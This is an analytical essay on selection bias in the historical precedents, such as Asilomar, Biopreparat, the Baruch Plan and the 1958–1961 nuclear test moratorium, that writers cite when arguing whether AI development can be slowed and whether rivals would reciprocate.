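# Selection bias in the historical precedents for AI restraint

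## What the charge of selective precedents says

People who want to slow the development of artificial intelligence often cite cases in which states and professions turned away from dangerous technologies. Biologists suspended certain experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, and the Soviet Union and the United States have both stopped testing nuclear weapons for long stretches. These cases serve as precedents for AI restraint, which could mean anything from delaying the training of the next model to permanently banning some kinds of system. Selection bias occurs when the precedents people cite differ systematically from the full set of cases. Readers will overrate restraint if they hear only about the successes and underrate it if they hear only about broken treaties.

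The inference at issue is that because restraint worked in certain past cases, it can work for AI, and rivals will believe in it. Few writers state all of this outright, but many state part of it. The essay *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* starts from precedents in which bans or crushing regulation stopped one industry while the rest of society moved on, and calls this a plausible future for AI. In *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, points to the Biological Weapons Convention as a moment when Cold War rivals agreed that a class of weapons served nobody. According to The Wire China's summary of his argument, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby wants Washington and Beijing to strike a deal on AI safety as Washington and Moscow once did on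 nuclear arms.

Critics usually object to the comparison between AI and earlier technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists the standard complaints: AI is a general-purpose technology, non-state actors do much of the research, and software is hard to detect. The charge of selective precedents concerns how the cases were chosen. Even if AI resembled nuclear weapons in every respect, a badly chosen set of cases would still be a poor guide.

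### Three questions, one set of cases

Writers use the same precedents to answer three separate questions:

1. Can anyone hold a technology back when there is something to gain from it?
2. If one side holds back, will its rivals do the same?
3. Will the rivals read the restraint as sincere?

Some terms need fixing first. *Restraint* is a decision not to develop, test, produce or deploy a technology that the actor could pursue and has some incentive to pursue. The part about incentive matters. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, begins a survey of unpursued technologies with machines that nobody builds because nobody wants them. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, argues that an AI likely to destroy its makers belongs in the same bin. That may be so, but a useless machine that nobody built is no evidence that people can resist a tempting one. (Most of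 her list consists of valuable technologies, and those do count.)

*Unilateral restraint* is restraint that begins without a binding agreement, whether or not it is conditional on what others do. The *sender* is the actor who shows restraint, and the *observer* is the rival who has to judge what it means. Reading the restraint *as sincere* means believing that the sender intends to keep to it and isn't using it to gain an advantage.

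Other writers define restraint differently, and which cases count as precedents depends on the definition. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), reserves the word for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, which would rule out every moratorium with an end date. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses "capability restraint" to mean people's ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it.

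Each case's outcome has one or more of four labels. In a *reciprocated* case, the observer answers with comparable restraint. In an *exploited* case, the observer uses the sender's restraint to gain ground, openly or in secret. In an *ignored* case, the observer's conduct does not change. In a *reversed* case, the sender resumes what it had given up.

Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing shows that a precedent can succeed on one of the three questions and fail on the other two. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reconstruct the episode largely from American records and memoirs. The Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985, renewed the halt several times and kept to it for 19 months. The moratorium succeeded on the first question, because a superpower gave up something it could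 do while its adversary went on doing it. It failed on the second, because the United States carried out more than 20 tests during those months and offered instead to let a Soviet team observe one in Nevada. It also failed on the third, since President Reagan seems to have seen the moratorium largely as propaganda.

The Americans had several reasons for refusing to join Gorbachev's test moratorium. Some believed that the Soviets had rushed through an unusual number of tests just beforehand, and Reagan told reporters that they had finished their testing and now wanted to stop the United States from catching up. The United States was in the middle of modernising its nuclear forces, while the Soviet programme had slowed, so a joint halt would have held back the Americans more. Officials also suspected that the proposal was aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence project.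 Gorbachev's private letter reached Washington only a day before the public announcement, which made the offer look like a publicity move. Nikita Khrushchev had also begun a test moratorium in 1958 and resumed testing three years later, and people in the administration were determined "never to be taken in again".

Their suspicion had some basis. Bidgood and Revill point to a Soviet paper from the preparations for the 1986 Reykjavik summit on how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons. This doesn't make the moratorium a trick, since a sender can intend to keep its word and also hope to gain from keeping it. But an observer who notices the hope of gain will find it hard to believe the intention is sincere.

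The episode is hard to classify. The United States ignored the moratorium while it lasted, and it ended in February 1987 after another American test, so it also counts as reversed. But Bidgood and Revill think it helped revive the subject of testing limits, and so prepared the way for a joint verification experiment in 1988 and the ratification of two older testing treaties in 1990. People could reasonably classify it in opposite ways, depending on the question they were asking and how many years they considered.

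An observer can also match restraint that it does not fully trust. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced unilateral nuclear measures, including cuts to tactical weapons, and Gorbachev answered with his own about a week later. Gorbachev appears to have readily believed Bush, but some of his advisers were more sceptical. Bidgood and Revill suggest that these advisers may have come round because the Soviet Union was nearly broke and disarmament was cheaper than the alternative.

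### How a set of cases can mislead

*Selection on the outcome* means choosing cases because of how they ended. Suppose someone wants to know how often a rival responds to unilateral restraint, and takes as examples the major arms control treaties that began with a one-sided step. Every case will show a response, since a treaty is a response. The success rate will be 100 percent, but only because the list leaves out the offers that nobody took up. Starting from a list of famous betrayals would bias the rate in the opposite direction.

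Selecting precedents that succeeded distorts the success rate, and it can also mislead people about what makes restraint work. Before Bush announced arms cuts on television in 1991, an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev and Bush then telephoned him. Taken alone, the case suggests that restraint works if you tell your rival first. Yet Gorbachev had also written to Reagan before going public in 1985, without success. Bidgood and Revill note that the basic procedure was the same both times, though Bush gave more detail and was more personally involved. They can't say whether that difference, the good relations between the two leaders by 1991, or the size of the American cuts mattered most. They also warn that three American and Soviet cases are too few to generalise from. Still, the sample has to include a failure to show that telling a rival first may not be enough.

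*Visibility bias* occurs when some kinds of case leave fewer records than others, so that even a scrupulous researcher undercounts them without choosing to. A treaty has a text, signatories and anniversaries, but a weapon that an official cancelled at the design stage may survive only as a file in an archive, which may be closed. Secret cheating also leaves few records, because the cheats hide it. Modest acts of restraint that a rival never noticed probably leave few as well, since nobody had occasion to write about them. Visibility bias can therefore hide both successes and failures of restraint, and there's no way to know in advance which it hides more.

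The last of the three concepts is the *reference class*, the set of past cases from which someone takes a base rate (the ordinary frequency of an outcome) for a new case. The choice of reference class can change the conclusion drawn from the spread of nuclear weapons. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues against an AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on the grounds that there were five recognised nuclear powers when the treaty began and four more countries have built the bomb since. Maas instead counts the nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, between 31 and 38 in all, and finds that most were abandoned. Both counts can be right, but the first leaves out the states that gave up their programmes, so it can't provide a base rate.

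The Free Beacon replies that most American allies held back because they expected the United States to defend them, and that the treaty had little to do with it. If that is correct, the relevant precedents for AI narrow again, to cases in which a state gave up a weapon and a protector offered something in its place. It is hard to see who could be that protector for the United States or China.

### Two charges that pull in opposite directions

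One charge is that advocates of restraint choose precedents that succeeded. Javorsky's article is a clear example. It presents the Biological Weapons Convention as a case of superpowers coming to their senses, and does not mention that the Soviet Union signed the convention and ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it. The convention looks like a textbook case of reciprocated restraint until that fact is included, which makes it a candidate for the worst case of exploited restraint on record. Advocates can select precedents this way without bad faith, because anyone who argues that something is possible will look for instances of it, and treaties are the easiest to find.

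Opponents of restraint also choose their precedents selectively. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, argued that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. NIPP (2026) cites Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union under Cold War arms control as precedents, but no case in which a rival complied. The charge of selectivity fits the academic literature less well than it fits writing meant to persuade. Hatz found that many of the works in the review draw cautionary lessons from nuclear history.

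The contrary charge is that the record makes restraint look rarer than it is. Maas, in the essay for Verfassungsblog, argues that people remember alarming new weapons and the failures of arms control, but pay little attention to technologies that someone proposed and nobody built. Any list of known cases therefore probably undercounts restraint. People also explain away the restraint they do see. When a state passes up a promising weapon, they conclude that the weapon would never have worked, and that the state would have raced for it otherwise. Grace gives an example that few people would think of. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills around 500,000 people a year.

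This charge has a weakness, which Maas partly concedes. Sometimes the people who cancelled a project really did think it unworkable or too expensive, and sometimes they were right. Those cases fail the test of incentive, so they are not restraint. The forgotten cases are a mixture of real restraint and abandoned dead ends, and nobody knows the proportions. Maas concludes only that the record is better than self-interest alone would predict, and adds that AI lacks several features that seem to have helped in the past, such as a long period of development with no profitable use along the way.

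The two charges mostly bear on different questions. A weapon secretly abandoned at the design stage is evidence that a state can hold back, but no rival knew about it, so none could reciprocate or wonder about motives. The strep A ban also involved no foreign adversary. A hundred more cases of this kind should raise the estimate for the first question, perhaps by a lot, and leave the estimates for the other two unchanged. The charge of collecting successes applies to those other two, where usable cases are scarcer and a single misclassified one can change the estimate. One can consistently accept both charges and conclude that states hold back more often than people suppose and that rivals respond less often than advocates hope.

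### What it means for whoever slows down first

A government or company considering slowing down before its rivals has to forecast how they will interpret the move. The question became practical in 2026, when Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and others proposed slowing the improvement of AI models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives two reasons, to buy time and to "signal seriousness to China", with negotiations to follow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already dismissed the idea in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes the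 remark, argues that serious talks require a shared interest in keeping control of AI, but not trust. All three positions involve forecasting how an observer will behave, and the behavior of past observers is one of the few sources of evidence for such forecasts.

Not every argument for going first depends on that forecast. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an American slowdown to slow China as well, because Chinese firms would have weaker American models to steal or to train their own on. If they are right, a slowdown would bring some of the benefit even if Beijing ignored it or saw it as a "Cold War tactic", a Chinese description quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. According to a summary from Fudan University, however, Anthropic thought that a pause by one laboratory alone would accomplish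 much less than a coordinated one.

For the part that does depend on the forecast, the possible mistakes have different consequences. A sender who underestimates its rivals' willingness to reciprocate misses an exchange like that of 1991, which took about a week to begin. A sender who overestimates it loses some of its lead, and how much depends on how soon it finds out. Under Lifland's plan, if the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens, the United States resumes development, as slowly as it can without losing. This fallback works against a rival who ignores restraint or exploits it openly, but works badly against one who exploits it in secret, which is the kind of case most likely to appear as a success in a list of treaties. Resuming also has lasting drawbacks. Khrushchev resumed nuclear testing in 1961, and this still counted against Gorbachev 24 years later.

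## Which precedents AI writers cite, and which they leave out

One can check whether AI writers choose their precedents selectively by reading their work. The scholarship on nuclear history is the easiest to check because Hatz has already reviewed it with a stated method. The rest, which takes more work to assemble, includes informal lists of technologies that people gave up, polemics against arms control, and the articles and radio features of autumn 2026, when proposals to slow AI led journalists to look for similar efforts that had worked.

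### The nuclear scholarship

Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. The search paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Works qualified if they were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which Hatz defined broadly enough to include Cold War arms racing. Hatz excluded those that barely discussed any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation for AI, or only called for applying existing international law to AI weapons. That left 43 works, some of which came from the reference lists of the others.

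These rules tilt the sample a little towards people who find nuclear history useful. A writer who saw no lessons in it and recommended nothing would not have qualified. The search also did not target magazines and newspapers, where some strong attacks on the idea of an "IAEA for AI" appeared. But many of the writers who qualified found nuclear history useful as a warning rather than as encouragement.

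Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. One group studies the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control. Another deals with strategy between rivals and includes ideas such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from trying to gain superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's attempt. A third uses nuclear agencies and treaties as models for international institutions. The last draws lessons for domestic safety regulation from nuclear power, including its liability law and incident reporting. Hatz finds this last group quite optimistic.

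The gloomier lessons come mostly from the early years of nuclear research and from the international institutions. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success, and Soviet spies later got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. Most works that consider an IAEA for AI also dwell on the model's limitations, including the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of inspecting software.

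The Baruch Plan is the failure that comes up most often in Hatz's review. In 1946 the United States, which then had the only atomic bombs, proposed through the financier Bernard Baruch that all countries hand the technology over to an international organisation, which would control the raw materials and hold a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity. The Americans would have given up their own bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union refused. One study in the review attributes the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Another concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and warns that rivals won't regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

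That warning is directly relevant to whether rivals will read restraint as sincere. But the Baruch Plan is an odd precedent because nobody showed any restraint. The United States made a conditional offer and kept building bombs while the talks continued. The plan is therefore evidence about how an observer judges a proposal from the side that is ahead, such as an American offer to slow AI, but it can't show how an observer judges a rival who has actually stopped.

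The same failure also encourages some writers in the review. For a few years after 1944, influential figures seriously discussed giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence. These writers take this as a sign that a shock can make radical proposals respectable for a while, and one group has revived the idea of international control for AI.

Hatz doesn't count the cautionary and encouraging works, so the balance between them is unknown. The charge that AI writers collect only successes fits this literature badly, but a narrower charge may hold. The failures in the review are mostly offers that other states turned down, secrets that leaked and institutions that struggled to enforce their rules. Hatz describes no case in which a government stopped doing something and waited to see how its rival would respond. The search terms may partly explain this, since the examples Hatz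 gives are mostly names of institutions and policies and don't include "moratorium". The individual works may well discuss such cases, because a chapter that covers 43 works has to leave out most of their content.

### Lists of things that people gave up

People who collect cases of restraint are easier to accuse of selection bias, because they set out to find restraint. Matthijs Maas has the largest collection and based an essay for Verfassungsblog on it. Maas has said it contains about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more investigation. Maas also grades the cases on how strong the restraint was and how well they transfer to advanced AI, but calls these grades subjective.

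The essay names about twenty cases of different kinds. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, with hundreds of thousands of times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Both cases look like restraint, but weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. American drivers may have dropped the electric car partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, as Maas suggests, but poor batteries surely contributed too.

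Maas classifies most of these odder cases as delays, separately from deliberate abandonment, so the essay doesn't mislead a careful reader. But the figure of 160 could, because quoting it as a count of cases of restraint overstates how many there were.

The essay gives reasons for holding back, such as cost, risk, a treaty or bureaucratic infighting. It includes almost nothing about how rivals reacted, because that wasn't Maas's question. This gap is most frustrating for death dust, which three countries, two of them soon to be adversaries of the third, gave up without an agreement. It would be useful to know whether any of them noticed what the others were doing.

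The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from Grace's group AI Impacts, has a stricter entry rule. It includes a case only if someone might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but passed it up because it would harm other people. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then pick a promising one to study. The rule excludes useless machines and abandoned dead ends, which is an improvement on a list like Maas's. But it also excludes every case in which people worried about the harm and went ahead anyway, even though AI Impacts is asking when ethical concerns can overcome a large incentive.

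AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value forgone in the three cases the group had investigated by late 2023. For geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially), the estimate is 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century. For nuclear power, it is 1 to 10 billion dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. For vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, it is 1 to 10 trillion dollars and 100,000 to a million lives for Covid-19 alone. Weapons get one line, among the plausible cases the group had not investigated. That line covers nuclear, chemical and biological arms and land mines "in some countries and at some times".

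Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, acknowledges limits to what the three cases can support. The biggest doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. Society might have gained enormously from faster vaccines, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna could have captured much of that gain. AI companies and their investors plainly expect to capture a good deal of the gain from AI. Korzekwa also thinks restraint as successful as that on nuclear power might still be inadequate for AI, because a single powerful system could endanger the whole world, whereas the danger from reactors grows with their number.

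Geoengineering is a weaker example of restraint than its place on the list suggests. Scientists treated research on it as taboo until 2006, when the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on spraying aerosols into the upper atmosphere. Within two years, the number of papers on the topic had grown more than twentyfold. But opponents continue to block the outdoor experiments that would have to come before any real use. One could reasonably say that restraint has held for these experiments even though it was reversed for research.

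None of the three cases involves an adversary who might cheat. Korzekwa comes closest in a footnote, which gives Soviet biological weapons research as the best example of a government secretly doing what others regard as unethical.

Charlie Harrison, another researcher on AI restraint, looked for closer parallels to AI. Harrison studied six technologies that had comparable commercial or geopolitical forces behind them and protest movements against them: geoengineering experiments, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs (the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer) and genetically modified crops. The estimates below show by how many percentage points protest raised the probability of each outcome.

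| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
| More ambitious British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| De facto European moratorium on new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
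| Domestic bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties after Reagan's move | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden's abandonment of its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

These are rough guesses. Harrison spent a few hours on each case and discloses having taken part in AI protests. The guesses are lower for outcomes that depend more on other governments. Harrison credits protest with the most influence on a national climate target and a university experiment, and the least on treaties and decisions about nuclear arsenals, which are the outcomes most like an AI slowdown between rival powers.

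Harrison originally defined the effect of protest as 100 percent minus the probability that the restraint would have happened without it. A reader objected that this treats the outcome as certain once there were protesters. Suppose a ban had a 60 percent chance with protest and a 40 percent chance without. Protest then added 20 points, but the original formula gives 60. Harrison changed the definition. The mistake is easy to make when every case on the list, here all six, ended in at least some restraint. So did the further cases that Harrison considered and set aside, such as Boeing's supersonic airliner and the American programme to lengthen the monsoon over Vietnam, so the collection contains no technology that went ahead in full despite opposition.

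Grace needed less historical evidence than the others, because a short list of slowed technologies is enough to answer people who assume that slowing one down would be radical and unheard of. Grace's list has about ten entries, including fracking, human cloning and early research on recombinant DNA. It also includes nuclear and biological weapons, with the caveat that these may just not be useful.

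Cloning and the genetic modification of people are the most interesting entries for anyone thinking about rivals. Grace believes they would make countries more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues them, and governments did not explicitly coordinate to avoid them. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. If Grace is right about the incentive, rivals can each hold back for their own reasons, without having to judge each other's sincerity.

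Grace also sets out the standard objection that a campaign against AI progress would mostly slow the United States and its more careful companies. Most of the technologies on the list can't be used to answer it because, like the strep A vaccines, they involved no foreign adversary. The same is true of the pharmaceutical industry, the main example in a later restatement of the case, *We can prevent progress*. *We can prevent progress* considers the reply that drug regulators only want companies to go as fast as is safe, and that slowing them down is an unfortunate side effect. It answers that the same approach would be enough for AI.

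### The failures that sceptics choose

Harrison was replying to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who asks in *The Coming Wave* (2023) whether humanity has ever said no to a technology. By Harrison's account, Suleyman thinks that general-purpose technologies spread by default. He points out that the Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727, Japan's shoguns shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactures, but all of them eventually had to give way. He adds that states routinely violate modern bans on chemical weapons. He considers nuclear weapons a possible exception, but notes that they are extremely hard to build and that the world has still come close to nuclear war.

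Japan appears on both sides of the argument. Maas lists the shoguns' restrictions on firearms as a delay of 250 years, while Suleyman treats their policy of isolation as a failure. They describe overlapping history but end their accounts at different points. Japan should be very encouraging to someone who wants ten more years for safety research, but not to someone who wants a technology gone for good. Harrison similarly argues against Suleyman that even a short pause in AI development might be vital, whatever happens in the long run.

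Harrison also rejects general-purpose technologies as the reference class. A few tinkerers developed electricity and the printing press without large corporations or arms races behind them, so the spread of those inventions may be a poor guide to what governments can do about a handful of AI companies. The objection is reasonable, though the differences don't all favor restraint. A small number of companies is easier to regulate than scattered tinkerers, but the money and national rivalry behind AI should make it harder to stop.

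The National Institute for Public Policy's paper *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites only failures as precedents. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny AI technology to its adversaries unilaterally, and they cite a third precedent besides Versailles and the Soviet Union.

Dodge and Hochberg point out that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was violating it and lacked the will to respond. That is a good warning about enforcement. But the victors of the First World War had imposed the limits on Germany, so the case offers little evidence about a state that gives up a weapon voluntarily, or about whether its rivals will believe it.

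Soviet conduct under Cold War arms control is a more relevant precedent, but the paper is surprisingly vague about it. Dodge and Hochberg write that the Soviets had an extremely poor record of compliance, but they name no treaty that the Soviets broke. For examples of Russian violations, they refer readers to a 2025 State Department report.

Their remaining precedent is Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to pool nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that schemes for governing a technology with both civilian and military uses can end up spreading it. That seems fair for any AI treaty that offers access to technology in return for good behaviour, but it has little bearing on a pause, which would withhold technology rather than share it. Atoms for Peace also has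 admirers, and is the model for a framework called "Chips for Peace" in one of the works Hatz reviews. According to a footnote in Dodge and Hochberg's paper, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section that discusses Atoms for Peace, from ideas that came out of one author's conversation with it.

### Asilomar, the freeze and the Manhattan Project

When some AI industry leaders called for a slowdown in 2026, American public radio cited a precedent from biology. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, asked whether AI leaders could follow the scientists' example, and described the difficulty as a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. A day later, KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) introduced a similar item on another programme.

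The best-known pause of this kind ended at Asilomar in California. Biologists had just learned to combine DNA from different kinds of life, and because nobody knew the risks, researchers voluntarily stopped work (Greenfieldboyce, 2025). In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar with a few lawyers and journalists. They agreed on laboratory safety protocols, and the research went on. The scientists also had a selfish reason to be careful, because the lawyers warned them that if they didn't take the lead, people who were less informed and less sympathetic to their enthusiasm would step in (Michigan Public, 2025).

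Asilomar is good evidence that laboratories competing for discoveries can stop together without a treaty. But those laboratories belonged to one profession, and the pause lasted less than a year. It is much weaker evidence about rival governments. In those same years the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, the secret biological weapons programme that would use the new genetics, so the same technology also provides a precedent for cheating by states.

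Campaigners have a different model, the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which Lovely (2026) recommends in *Freeze AI!*. The movement began with a four-page appeal by Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, for the United States and the Soviet Union to ban all further testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In 1980, 59 percent of voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved the idea, in places that Reagan carried. In June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York. Similar measures passed almost everywhere they were on the ballot, in votes that covered roughly a third of the American electorate.

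Forsberg deliberately made the proposal bilateral. She thought most of the public avoided campaigns for unilateral measures, and that a freeze on both sides would attract overwhelming support. Arms Control Association's *Freeze!* likewise describes the demand as mutual and verifiable. The movement's popularity is therefore poor evidence of how the public would respond to a one-sided slowdown of AI. It is no evidence of how a rival would respond to one, because the two governments never adopted the freeze. Lovely uses the movement mainly as an example of mass organising, in which a simple demand opened a technical debate to ordinary voters, and it is a fair choice for that purpose.

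Accounts differ on what the movement achieved. Harrison credits it with helping to shift Reagan towards negotiation, and so with a modest contribution to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles. Hudson Institute's *China's nuclear weapons explosion* argues that a freeze would have ruled the treaty out by leaving thousands of Soviet SS-20 warheads in place and preventing the United States from deploying missiles in response. Both could be right, since pressure from the movement may have pushed Reagan towards talks, and the defeat of its demand for a freeze may have left him with something to trade.

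The Hudson Institute also recalls that supporters in the House of Representatives had to adjourn and write a fifty-page paper on why a freeze would allow new engines for the B-52 bomber but not new wings. Anyone drafting a freeze on AI would face similar questions about which improvements make an existing model a new one.

Some campaigners had taken the nuclear freeze movement as their model. Rothman answered them in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (December 2026) by quoting the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the original freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Krauthammer was judging the policy, and someone could agree with him while still learning from how the movement won votes.

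American officials tend to cite a precedent for going faster. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that in 2024 a commission reporting to Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and that in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons believes nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and singles out the Manhattan Project framing, along with comparisons to nuclear command and control and to nuclear safety.

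Gibbons accepts part of the analogy. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model, so the comparison shows the danger of giving one person that much responsibility. But the analogy fails in another respect, because a nuclear weapon kills directly, whereas a released model does its damage later, when people misuse it. The Manhattan Project is also a selected case. Officials who invoke it recall a government that raced to build a dangerous technology and succeeded, and writers who cite Cold War restraint have to contend with that precedent.

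### Three cases that rarely appear

Three Cold War episodes are relevant to how rivals respond to restraint: the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the American renunciation of biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme that ran alongside it, and President Carter's deferral of the neutron bomb in 1978. The table shows whether each episode appears in six works or projects, all checked in full.

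| Work | Purpose | Cases cited | Outcomes reported | Test moratorium | Biopreparat | Neutron bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatz | Review how scholars use nuclear history | Baruch Plan, Manhattan Project, IAEA, arms control treaties | Mixed, with many warnings | No | No | No |
| Maas, in Verfassungsblog | Argue that restraint is possible and undercounted | About twenty, from death dust to sawmills | Delay or abandonment | No | No | No |
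| AI Impacts, list and entry rule | Learn when ethical concerns beat incentives | Three investigated, about a dozen others named | Mostly restraint | No | No | No |
| Korzekwa | Draw lessons from the three investigated cases | Geoengineering, nuclear power, vaccine trials | Restraint, with doubts about the incentive | No | In a footnote, without the name | No |
| Harrison | Estimate the influence of protest | Six technologies | At least partial restraint | No | No | No |
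| Dodge and Hochberg | Oppose AI arms control | Versailles, Soviet compliance, Atoms for Peace | Failure | No | No | No |

The table is a small convenience sample of English-language works, and two of its six entries rest on the same three case studies. A "no" applies only to a work's main text and notes. Any of the three episodes may appear in Maas's longer collection or in the 43 works behind Hatz's review. Hatz also had little reason to mention Biopreparat, because the review has a nuclear focus. The table does not cover Grace, Suleyman or the journalism of 2026, so it supports no conclusions about them.

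Even so, the omissions are not quite what one would expect if writers simply picked the precedents that helped their side. Biopreparat is about the best example an opponent of arms control could cite, but Dodge and Hochberg never mention it and rely on Versailles instead. The only reference to Soviet biological weapons research in the sample comes from Korzekwa, who was summarising a project on successful restraint.

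Familiarity may explain these choices more than motive does. Versailles and the Manhattan Project are famous, so a writer who needs an example will think of them first. The writers' research questions matter too. Maas and AI Impacts studied why people hold back, Harrison studied whether protest works, and Hatz mapped a literature. None of them asked what one side concludes when its rival stops, so they had no particular reason to look for cases that would help answer that question.

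## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 and held off for almost three years without a treaty. The Soviet Union then resumed with a series of tests that included the largest man-made explosion in history. The episode is useful because officials wrote down at the time what they thought their rival's restraint meant. Most of the available records are American, so they are better evidence of what American officials believed than of what Soviet leaders intended.

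Some of Reagan's officials remembered the moratorium as a trick, and the records partly support them. But the records also show that American scientists secretly ran small nuclear experiments during the halt, and that by August 1961 President Kennedy had concluded that the United States should test again soon.

### How the halt began

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. Fallout from an American explosion in 1954 reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to the death of one of its crew, and opposition to testing grew around the world. That year, President Eisenhower told his advisers that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot".

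The Soviet government acted first, announcing on 31 March 1958 that it was halting its nuclear tests. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, called it "peculiar" to make this promise just after finishing a test series of unprecedented intensity. He also noted that the announcement allowed the Soviet Union to test again if the United States carried out a series it had already announced. The United States went ahead with the series.

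American officials were less dismissive in private. Three days before the announcement, State Department analysts had concluded that the Soviets probably saw a ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb without giving up much themselves, and that it might also help Moscow resist Chinese requests for nuclear weapons. Soviet self-interest therefore made a halt more believable in 1958, though it later counted against Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium. The difference may be that the United States also wanted fewer nuclear powers but did not want its own missile defence project held back.

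The Soviet announcement also embarrassed Washington. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked in April whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and reported that about 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would open, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. He would renew the halt each year if inspection was working and wider arms control was making progress. Britain joined the offer, encouraged by a promise of American weapon designs. A week later, Khrushchev accepted the date for talks, according to an official chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights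 organisation.

Eisenhower had some reason to think the United States could safely halt testing. A working group under the physicist Hans Bethe expected the country to lead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of 1958. But the State Department's published record of the group's conclusions shows that its members could not agree on whether stopping would be a net military gain.

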